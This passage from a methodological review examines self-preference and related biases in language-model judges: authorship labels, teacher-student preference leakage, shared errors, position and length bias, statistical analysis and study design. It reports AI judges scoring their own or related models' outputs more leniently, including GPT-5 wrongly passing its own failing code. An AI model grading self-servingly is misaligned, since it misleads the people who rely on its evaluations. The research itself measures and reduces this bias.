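The label changed the score by about 0.43 points, regardless of who had made the selection. The true author made almost no difference, but this shows only that the matching worked, because the researchers had picked pairs that the judge already scored alike.

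All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. In the next table, the first column of figures shows each judge's blind gap, uncorrected for quality, and the two label columns show the change from the blind scores.

| Judge | Blind gap, own minus others | "Own" label | "Another model" label | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
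| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

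The blind gap is almost uncorrelated with the size of a judge's label effect (−0.14, though with only ten judges). Qwen3.6-35B gave its own selections much lower blind scores than the others', yet it had the largest label effect.

For six judges, the "own" label raised scores relative to the blind prompt, and the other label lowered them. These two effects are less certain than the difference between the labels, because the labelled prompts also included a statement that the author had chosen the items "as most useful for writing a single fictional narrative", which was missing from the blind prompt. A third label, such as "a selection made earlier", would have been a better baseline.

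The two labels also differ in more than whether they attribute the selection to the judge itself. "Another language model" identifies the selection as a machine's, and some judges may mark down machine work in general. Chae and colleagues avoided real model names for a similar reason. In an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues, the name "Claude" raised scores regardless of which model was judging, so scores given under a named label can reflect reputation instead of self-preference.

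To see whether the effect extends to ordinary text, Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals by the same ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 first rewrote the proposals in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. As a share of the scale, this is less than a third of the effect on story selections. The label also raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

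Other tests of labels on ordinary text disagree. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one dataset but not clearly on the other. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, telling judges which model wrote each medical answer reduced their self-preference by about 8%. Perhaps developers have trained recent models to avoid open favouritism, which is easier to notice when a judge ranks answers from named models than when it scores one item. The judge also learns which model wrote each competing answer, so the two experiments aren't equivalent.

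The label effect matters most in systems that tell a model it is reviewing its own work, such as when a model revises its own draft. A blind leaderboard doesn't tell the judge who wrote each answer, so the effect could explain self-preference there only if the judge worked out the author without being asked, and none of these experiments shows that judges do this.

### Learning from the same teacher

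Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges overrate "student" models that learned from the judge or from one of its relatives. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, so the three students differed only in their teacher. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The teachers then judged pairs of students.

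The leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20%, so the leakage score is 20%. Each student faces both judges, as in a column contrast, so a student's quality alone can't produce the score.

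| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that most pairs of models show leakage, but every pair with a high score includes Gemini. A pair's score can't show which judge is responsible. Gemini may strongly favour its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama may both mark down Gemini's style. A judge unrelated to all three teachers would help distinguish these explanations.

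Leakage depends on how closely the judge and teacher are related. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6% when the teachers judged, 8.9% when closely related models did, and 2.8% when the judges were older related models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Older models may also judge more randomly, which would lower the score regardless of the relationship.

The score also depends on how the student learns. The 23.6% score came from training on the teacher's answers. It was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of answers the student had written, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. This suggests that students mainly pick up the teacher's way of writing.

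The judges could not reliably identify their students' answers. Shown one answer at a time, they were right 41% to 53% of the time. A small classifier trained for the task identified the teacher behind 82.4% of answers, so the students' writing did differ recognisably by teacher. Judges can therefore favour a related style without being able to identify its source. Llama, however, was right only 29.8% of the time when choosing between two answers. If it answered every question, that is far enough below chance to suggest it could tell the answers apart but attributed them to the wrong model.

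Li and colleagues also had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features. The leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Part of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, since answers rewritten by one model will sound more alike. Changing only the wording reduced the GPT-4o and Gemini score to 11.2%, almost as much as removing the style did.

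*Beyond the Surface* also reports that an answer's style and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training affect self-preference. But the student experiment is the clearest evidence that training can create favouritism, because the researchers controlled what each student learned.

### Making the same mistakes

A judge may also favour models that get the same things wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score called CAPA, which asks how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict:

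CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, take two models that each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, CAPA is 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25. (The full version uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its final choice.)

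Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model separately, using their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the evaluated models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama was the more accurate of the two on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

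Goel and colleagues call judges' preference for similar models "affinity bias", by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, and models similar to the judge give more of those answers. This would produce the same correlation between similarity and scores.

One could test whether shared beliefs fully explain a judge's preference for similar models by dividing wrong answers into those that match the judge's own answer and those that don't. If the judge still gives similar models more credit for mistakes it doesn't share, something other than shared beliefs must be involved.

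Shared errors also affect panels of judges. Pombal and colleagues examined requirements that all the evaluated models had failed, so every "pass" was a mistake. Five judges from different families agreed more often than chance would predict on which ones to pass (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 for instruction-following and 0.15 for programming). Shared training could explain this, but so could some failures being harder to spot than others.

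Test difficulty doesn't seem to explain GPT-5's leniency towards its own code, because each comparison used the same tests for both models. On program tests that GPT-5 and a comparison model had both failed, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the comparison model. The estimates are imprecise, and the lowest interval runs from 3 to 13. The gap could still arise if GPT-5 misunderstood a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

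These were objective tests, so vague grading criteria can't be the only cause of self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. Vague criteria may still make self-preference worse. Pombal and colleagues found more of it on medical criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, and Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics questions.

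### Looking inside the judge

Researchers can also study what happens inside a judge as it reads an answer. Each layer of the model turns the text into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) compared the hidden states for answers with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. Each type of cue tended to shift the hidden states in a particular direction.

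The researchers then changed the hidden states directly. Adding the shift to an answer without the cue lowered its score, much as the cue would have. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. A random shift of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. The researchers conclude that these directions can control the score, but not that bias normally works through them.

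A shift that lowers scores may represent "this is a bad answer" more than any specific bias. Xu and colleagues tested this by applying one cue's direction to another cue. The effect was 2 to 2.5 times smaller than with the matching direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than with a random one, so the directions seem partly specific to each cue and partly shared. Comparing them with the direction for answers that really are worse would make the shared part easier to interpret.

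None of the cues was the judge's own writing. The closest was a false source label, which tests the effect of a model's reputation rather than self-preference. On average, putting "GPT-2:" before an answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 0.38 on a ten-point scale, while "GPT-4:" changed it by about 0.01.

The method could connect the findings on labels to those on blind judging. A researcher could find the direction in a judge's hidden states that separates "your own selection" from "another language model" in Chae and colleagues' prompts, then check whether the states shift along it when the judge reads its own unlabelled text. If subtracting that shift removed the judge's blind self-preference without changing its scores for other models, that would be strong evidence that judges infer authorship without labels and that this inference affects their scores.

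| Proposed cause | Design that would isolate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising its own text | Paraphrase answers so that the judge can't identify them, with quality unchanged | Suggestive. Recognition and preference rise together, but shared style or training could explain both |
| Familiar text | Change how predictable an answer is to the judge, with quality unchanged | A consistent association in several studies. The causal share could be anything from none to all |
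| Authorship labels | Cross the true author with the displayed author on the same items | Strong for story selections, weaker for research proposals and mixed elsewhere |
| Learning from the same teacher | Train identical students on different teachers' answers | Strong evidence that training can cause favouritism, but only in pairs that include Gemini |
| Shared mistakes | Compare wrong answers that match the judge's own with wrong answers that don't | Strong correlation with similarity. Nobody has separated shared beliefs from a liking for similar models |
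| An internal sense of authorship | Find the hidden-state direction for "own" and remove it during blind judging | Untested for a judge's own text. Similar methods work for other cues in small open models |

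## How should the results be analysed, and how large must the study be?

The four-family study contains 9,312 judgments, but they come from only 194 prompts and four judges, with 48 judgments per prompt. If a prompt happens to suit both Qwen's answers and the Qwen judge, that affects many of its 48 judgments, so they provide less information than 48 judgments on separate prompts would. An analysis that treats all 9,312 as independent can therefore give an interval that is much too narrow.

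### Treating prompts as the data

The simplest remedy is to calculate the bias separately for each prompt. A study with 194 prompts then has 194 estimates, and the standard error of their average is their standard deviation divided by √194. In a regression, the remedy is to cluster the standard errors by prompt, which allows judgments on the same prompt to be related in any way and assumes independence only between prompts.

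A third option is the bootstrap, which Awuni and colleagues used. They drew 194 prompts at random with replacement, kept all the judgments on each, and recalculated the family preference. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results ran from 5.3 to 8.4 percentage points.

Repeated judgements of the same prompt are not independent, and analysing them as independent samples makes the standard error too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes clustered standard errors for this reason. Prompts can also be related, as when ten questions are about the same document, so *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) includes the number of sources in study planning. The usual normal approximation is unreliable when there are few independent units, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred data points.

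### A model with a term for everything that repeats

A mixed-effects model handles prompts, judges and evaluatees together. For a shared pool with pointwise scores, it extends the additive model:

*y*<sub>jmq</sub> = *μ* + *γ* × own + *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>m</sub> + *c*<sub>q</sub> + *d*<sub>mq</sub> + *h*<sub>jq</sub> + *g*<sub>jm</sub> + *e*<sub>jmq</sub>

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
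| *γ* × own | Average self-preference; "own" is 1 when the judge wrote the answer |
| *a*<sub>j</sub> | Leniency of judge *j* |
| *b*<sub>m</sub> | Standing of evaluatee *m* |
| *c*<sub>q</sub> | Prompts on which every model scores high or low |
| *d*<sub>mq</sub> | One answer being unusually good or bad, as all the judges see it |
| *h*<sub>jq</sub> | A judge being harsh or generous on one prompt, whoever answered |
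| *g*<sub>jm</sub> | Pair effects that have nothing to do with self-judging |
| *e*<sub>jmq</sub> | Everything else, including noise between runs |

The model is "mixed" because it estimates *γ* directly, as a fixed effect, but treats most of the other terms as random effects, which are draws from a distribution whose spread it estimates. For pairwise verdicts, the same terms can predict the log-odds that an answer wins. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses such a model and gives each judge a discrimination parameter, which allows for flat judges. Koster and colleagues explain how to fit the social relations model to yes-or-no outcomes and counts, as well as scores.

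Leaving a term out of a model can make a result look far more certain than it is. The model behind Chae and colleagues' estimate of +0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) uses a single self-preference value for all ten judges. It therefore treats the 900 scores that judges gave their own selections as 900 pieces of evidence about self-preference, although they come from only ten judges.

When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary by judge (a "random slope"), the interval became −0.08 to 0.44. A hand calculation gives nearly the same result. Self-preference had a standard deviation of 0.41 across the 10 judges, so the standard error is 0.41 / √10 = 0.13, and the interval extends about 0.25 on either side of 0.18. The number of scores doesn't enter this calculation.

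If researchers average self-preference over several judges and want the result to apply to other judges, their model should let self-preference vary by judge through a random slope. If they are interested only in the judges they tested, they can estimate a separate *γ* for each. Four or five judges are too few to estimate the variation between judges well, and the interval for the average may be too narrow even with a random slope.

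### These models, or models in general?

The lifts for the four families were 8.4, 7.6, 7.6 and 3.4 points, an average of 6.75. The bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 8.4 reflects how much that average might change with different prompts, but not with different families, because every bootstrap sample contains the same four.

To ask about model families in general, we can treat the four lifts as the data. Their standard deviation is 2.3 points, so the standard error of the average is 2.3 / √4, or about 1.1. With only four values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of 1.96:

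6.75 ± 3.18 × 1.13 = about 3 to 10 points

This second interval is a rough calculation from the lifts published by Awuni and colleagues, who don't report the interval themselves. The calculation assumes that the four families resemble a random sample of all families, but they are all open models of about the same age. The lifts also depend on one another, because each judge appears in the comparison group for the other three families. Even so, the interval excludes zero, which is decent evidence for a study of four families.

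Someone who will keep using the same four judges needs the first interval, while someone claiming that language models in general favour related models needs the second. Adding prompts will narrow the first interval but hardly change the second.

### Permutation tests and the right null

A permutation test shuffles the data in a way that would make no difference if there were no bias, then checks how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large as the real one. To test family preference, a researcher can shuffle which judge gave which verdicts within each prompt.

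The shuffled results may not average zero, because shuffling the judges leaves the quality of the answers unchanged. For the row contrast in the four-family study, they averaged +8.4 points for Qwen and −8.0 for Yi. Comparing Qwen's row contrast of 16.0 with zero would therefore count 8.4 points of quality as bias. It should be compared with 8.4, which leaves 7.6 points, the same as Qwen's column contrast.

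Awuni and colleagues report p = 0.0002 for the overall preference when they permuted within prompts, and p = 0.038 when they shuffled the family labels. The first is about the smallest value that 5,000 permutations can give. The second test can't give strong evidence with only four families. There are 24 ways to assign four family labels to four judges, and one of them is the true assignment, so the p-value can hardly fall below 1/24, or about 0.04, however strong the preference.

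### Where the error in a score comes from

Zhu and colleagues give a formula for the variance of one model's benchmark score when *K* judges, drawn at random from a panel of *K*<sub>tot</sub>, score *m* answers to each of *n* scenarios:

variance = *σ*²<sub>scenario</sub> / *n* + *σ*²<sub>answer</sub> / *nm* + *σ*²<sub>residual</sub> / *nmK* + (*σ*²<sub>judge</sub> / *K*) × (*K*<sub>tot</sub> − *K*) / (*K*<sub>tot</sub> − 1)

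The first term comes from some scenarios being harder for the model than others, and only adding scenarios reduces it. The second comes from the model answering differently each time. The third combines the judges' noise with any interactions the formula leaves out. The last comes from which judges happened to be drawn, and it does not depend on *n* or *m*.

For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, with 80 scenarios and one answer to each, their estimates give:

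| Judges used, out of five | Variance from scenarios, answers and noise | Variance from the choice of judges | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.339 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.127 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.057 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.10 |

With one judge, the choice of judge accounts for about 96% of the variance. This share falls to zero with all five judges because the formula treats them as the only judges of interest. If they are meant to represent judges in general, the last fraction in the formula is dropped, and the standard deviation with five judges is about 0.28 instead of 0.10.

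These figures describe a single model's score. When the same judge scores two models, its general leniency cancels out of the difference between their scores, so the choice of judge affects a ranking less than the table suggests.

### Three ways to spend the same calls

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of using a fixed number *B* of judge calls per scenario. All five judges can score each answer, a randomly chosen judge can score each answer, or the judges can take turns. Apart from the scenario term, the variances are:

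- all judges: (*K*<sub>tot</sub> × *σ*²<sub>answer</sub> + *σ*²<sub>residual</sub>) / *nB*
- random judge: (*σ*²<sub>answer</sub> + *σ*²<sub>judge</sub> + *σ*²<sub>residual</sub>) / *nB*
- rotation: (*σ*²<sub>answer</sub> + *σ*²<sub>residual</sub>) / *nB*

Using all the judges on each answer leaves fewer answers to average over. Random assignment gives some judges more answers than others. Rotating through the judges avoids both problems, provided the scenarios are shuffled so that no judge gets all the questions on one topic.

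They tested this on their five-model tables, for which each model had answered each of 80 MT-Bench scenarios ten times and held five conversations for each of 50 MindEval scenarios. They drew 5,000 samples of each size and counted how often the top-ranked model differed from the top-ranked model in the full panel.

| Method | Top model changed, MT-Bench, 5 calls per scenario | Same, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
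| One judge for everything | 51.3% | about 50% |
| Random judge for each answer | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20.0% | 0.2% |

The single judge doesn't improve with more calls. Two of the five judges prefer a different model from the panel's choice, and Qwen scores Gemini and itself almost equally. A judge drawn at random will therefore disagree with the panel about half the time. On MindEval, a single judge changed the winner in 20% of samples, while the other three methods never did.

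The MT-Bench percentages seem worse than they are. The panel's top two models, Gemini and GPT, are only 0.03 points apart, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

Rotating judges cancels their differences from the panel's average but leaves any bias in that average. The three judges other than Gemini and GPT put Gemini ahead by 0.16 points. All five judges together put it ahead by only 0.03, mainly because GPT scores its own answers 0.47 above Gemini's. Rotating all five would estimate the 0.03 gap efficiently, but it would not remove GPT's effect on that gap.

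### Why more prompts cannot replace more judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives a similar formula for the difference between two evaluatees. Nine judges scored up to 59 systems, each a model with a particular prompt set-up, for a total of 350,000 judgments. With *n* prompts, *K* judges and *r* runs, the error variance of one system is

pair effects / *K* + (system × prompt) / *n* + (system × prompt × judge) / *nK* + run noise / *nKr*

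where each name stands for the variance of that effect. The judges' leniency is missing because it cancels. Pair effects remain, and only more judges reduce them. The smallest difference that would count as significant is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

On MT-Bench prompts, with scores from 0 to 5, this threshold is 0.63 points for one judge and 30 prompts. With 80 prompts it is 0.54, and Anand's figures imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited prompts. For the same number of calls, the figures give a threshold of about 0.39 with four judges and 30 prompts, compared with 0.52 with one judge and 120 prompts.

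A true difference at the threshold would be significant only half the time. For the usual 80% power, the multiplier is 2.8 instead of 1.96, which raises the 0.63 threshold to 0.90. The thresholds would be lower if Anand's panel excluded its outdated judge and its deliberately weak one.

Anand also warns that resampling only the prompts, as careful researchers usually do, gives intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow for comparisons meant to hold beyond one judge.

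The problem nearly disappears in Anand's pairwise test, where pair effects are so small compared with the differences between systems that one judge is enough to rank the systems. But these ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4-mini, which any competent judge can tell apart. The pair effects still had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which is negligible for such a ranking but not when trying to detect a family preference of 6.7 points.

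### Scores, ties and missing verdicts

Linear models treat a step from 9 to 10 as equal to a step from 5 to 6, which may not be how the judge uses the scale. Bias is also harder to detect when scores are near either end of the scale. Gemini gave its own MT-Bench answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, so it had almost no room to favour them more. A cumulative-link model allows for both problems by treating each score as a range on a hidden continuous scale and estimating where the ranges begin. Zhu and colleagues kept the linear model because it gives a simple variance formula. A bias study can fit both models and check whether they agree on the direction of the effect.

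A common choice is to count a tie as half a point for each answer. In the four-family study, Awuni and colleagues averaged the two orders, after which 62.3% of the observations were fractional, so they used a logistic regression that accepts fractions. A researcher who wants to know whether a judge avoids choosing should model ties as a separate outcome.

The analysis also needs a rule for unreadable verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats unreadable replies, and how the software handles them, as part of the judge's reliability. Software that records every unreadable reply as "A" adds its own position bias. Replies may not be missing at random. Anand found that some reasoning models returned nothing when the token limit left room only for a score, which could remove a judge from the panel without anyone noticing.

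Researchers can bound how much unreadable verdicts could change the estimate. In Awuni and colleagues' replication with smaller judges, 4.5% of the verdicts were unreadable and the family preference was 6.6 points. If the unreadable verdicts were spread evenly and all of them would have counted against family preference, the estimate would fall to about 3.3 points but remain positive.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

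Studies often report a judge's accuracy as the share of verdicts that match human labels. A judge that guesses between two answers will match half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Reliability without Validity* compares the two measures for 21 judges, including these three:

| Judge | RewardBench, raw | RewardBench, *κ* | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, *κ* |
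|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.6% | 0.90 | 84.9% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 88.3% | 0.75 | 83.2% | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 82.9% | 0.62 | 81.0% | 0.41 |

RewardBench, a set of answer pairs labelled as better and worse, is the clearer example. Qwen's score of 82.9% is only 5.4 points below GPT-4o's 88.3%, but Qwen makes nearly 50% more errors and its kappa is well below GPT-4o's.

Chance agreement can't explain most of the much larger gap on MT-Bench, although the paper attributes that gap to it too. With three equally common labels (A, B and tie), chance agreement is one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Kappa apparently includes the pairs that people called ties, which the raw figure leaves out. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from judges picking a winner in those pairs, so both measures should cover the same items.

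A high kappa doesn't rule out bias. Gemini errs in only 4.4% of its RewardBench verdicts, but if a judge's errors at that rate all favoured one model, that model would gain up to 4.4 points.

### Choices that can change the answer

If ten unbiased judges each get a separate test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Holm's method reduces this risk by comparing the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Chae and colleagues used Holm's method for their ten judges, and Awuni and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg for their four families.

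The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers ran, including those they leave out of the paper. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and applying Holm's method to those.

The plan should also include exclusion rules. Removing two flat judges reduced Chae and colleagues' estimate from +0.18 to almost zero, so a researcher who chose the rule after seeing the results could have used it to get either conclusion. Awuni and colleagues set their rules before calculating any preference. The rules removed Falcon, six of the 200 prompts, and one of the three human annotators. That annotator barely agreed with the other two and left no notes, while the others left at least 229 each.

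Some analysis choices have no right answer, such as how to count ties or which prompts to include. Awuni and colleagues ran 72 reasonable combinations of them. Family preference was positive in all 72 but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, with a median of 10.5. These results reuse the same data, so they are far from 72 independent confirmations, but they do show that the direction of the effect is much more secure than its size.

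### How many models, prompts and repeats?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether language models in general favour their own answers, using a full shared pool and scores from 1 to 10. The smallest average self-preference the study can detect with 80% power is roughly

(*t*<sub>0.975</sub> + *t*<sub>0.80</sub>) × √[(*τ*² + *σ*² / *P*) / *M*]

for *M* models and *P* prompts. Here *τ* is the standard deviation of self-preference between models, *σ*² is the variance of the noise on one prompt, and the two *t* values, with *M* − 1 degrees of freedom, add up to about 2.8 in a large study and 3.1 with ten models.

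The MT-Bench table gives rough planning values. The five double-centred figures have a standard deviation of 0.36, and the residual variance averages about 1.

| Models | 50 prompts | 200 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Doubling the number of models improves a study's sensitivity far more than using twenty times as many prompts, which makes almost no difference. A study with 10 models and 200 prompts takes 20,000 calls and can detect effects as small as 0.36 points. With 20 models and 50 prompts, a study takes the same number of calls and can detect effects as small as 0.26 points.

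For a claim about only the ten models tested, the standard error no longer includes *τ*. With 200 prompts it is √(1 / 2,000), or 0.022, so the study can detect an average bias of about 0.06 points in these models, although it could miss a bias six times as large in models generally. For one named model among the ten, the smallest detectable bias is about 0.20 points, or 0.26 if its p-value has to pass the first step of Holm's method.

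A researcher could plan the study as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim concerns particular models or models in general, and choose the smallest bias that would matter. Take 0.25 points in models generally.
2. Estimate *τ* and *σ*² from a pilot or an earlier study. Five models give a poor estimate of *τ*. The 95% interval around 0.36 runs from about 0.2 to 1.0, so it is worth recalculating after the first ten models.
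3. Choose the number of models. The table suggests 20, preferably from many developers, since close relatives add little new information.
4. Choose the number of prompts. Fifty seems enough in the table, but the formula ignores the possibility that self-preference varies from prompt to prompt. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit for 20 models rises from 0.26 to 0.33 with 50 prompts, but only from 0.24 to 0.26 with 200. The larger number is safer.
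5. Use one run per answer. Anand found a single run best at every budget tested, and Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend new scenarios over repeated answers. Repeat perhaps a tenth of the calls to measure the noise, with response caching turned off. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeats at first came back as stored copies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.
6. Cut the calls that add least. Twenty models and 200 prompts would take 80,000 calls, but only 4,000 of those are self-judgments. If each judge scores its own answer and four others per prompt, with the four rotating, the total falls to 20,000. The extra noise is small compared with *τ*.
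7. Simulate the study before running it. Generate artificial scores with a known self-preference, fit the planned model, and count how often it finds the effect. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that models recommend, describes software for this and notes that a report from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends the same approach.

The simulation should also include runs with no self-preference. If more than about 5% of them give a significant result, the planned analysis has a fault, such as treating related judgments as independent, and the researcher should fix it before paying for the calls.

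## Which methods reduce the bias, and how is that tested?

A study that tests a method for reducing bias has to run the judge on the same items with and without the method. It also has to check that accuracy hasn't fallen along with the bias, because otherwise a judge that always answers "tie" would pass the test.

A method for reducing bias needs a test that it doesn't automatically pass. For example, showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts differ removes position bias by design. This method would score perfectly on a test of order consistency even if its final verdicts were poor. Agreement with human labels is a better test.

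The choice of judges can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Yang and colleagues tested their remedy for self-preference, scoring five criteria separately, on four of their most biased judges. If they compared the new scores with the ones they had used to pick those judges, some of the drop in measured bias would have occurred without the remedy, because extreme scores are partly due to chance.

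### Eight remedies and a baseline

Soumik (2026), which shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' study of order effects, compared nine strategies, including a plain baseline prompt. The judges were five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all from 2025 or earlier. The main results cover four remedies: showing both orders, a five-part rubric, reasoning before the verdict, and all three combined.

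Each judge compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and about 200 from LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. The table shows the change in agreement with the labels, in percentage points, first on MT-Bench and then on LLMBar.

| Judge | Both orders | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +7.3 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
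| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |

Soumik reports in some places that three of the MT-Bench gains survive Holm's correction for 20 comparisons, and in another that two do. The number depends on the test. With p-values from a mixed-effects regression, the surviving gains are those from the combined method for Claude and Flash and from reasoning for Claude. The gain from reasoning for Claude does not survive under McNemar's test, a simpler paired test.

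Ties explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs ties, but with the plain prompt every judge except Claude called only 12 to 17 of them ties. Showing both orders creates more ties, which brings those judges closer to the human labels. On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie is an error and extra ties can only lower accuracy. Scoring a tie as half a point would remove most of that loss, since a judge that reverses its choice is right in one of the two orders.

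Claude's improvement is more convincing. It already declared 98 ties with the plain prompt, but often on the wrong pairs. Having it reason before judging cut these ties to 14 and raised agreement on both benchmarks.

Better agreement did not always mean less bias. Soumik also tested the judges on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

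| Judge | Baseline | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

The combined method gave three of the five judges their best agreement on MT-Bench, but it shifted the preferences of four towards longer answers. The individual figures are rough because there were only 50 pairs, but they give no evidence that the method reduces length bias.

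The largest bias in the study was a preference for formatted text over plain prose with the same content. It ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini Pro. Reasoning before judging lowered it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Some of the judges' preference could still be reasonable, since headings and lists can make an answer easier to read.

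### Has position bias disappeared?

Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, contrary to earlier studies, because no judge scored above 0.04 on position bias. But that test used two identical answers, which judges can easily recognise as a tie.

Soumik's MT-Bench results suggest that the bias persists on real answers. Showing both orders turned a net 42 of Gemini Pro's verdicts into ties, of which 34 had favored the first answer and 8 the second. For Flash, 28 had favored the first and 6 the second. Random reversals would have split about evenly between the two positions. The other three judges' results lean in the same direction as Pro's and Flash's.

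*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that more accurate judges are less likely to reverse their verdict when the order of the answers is swapped. Across eight Qwen3 and MiniMax models on LLMBar, accuracy and the reversal rate had a correlation of −0.957. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed on 32% of pairs, and even MiniMax-M2.7 reversed on 14.7%. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a judge that reverses must be wrong in one of the two orders. The study also covered only two model families, so the correlation may not hold for other judges. Still, choosing a more accurate judge is a sensible first step against position bias, though not against self-preference, which doesn't reliably shrink as models improve.

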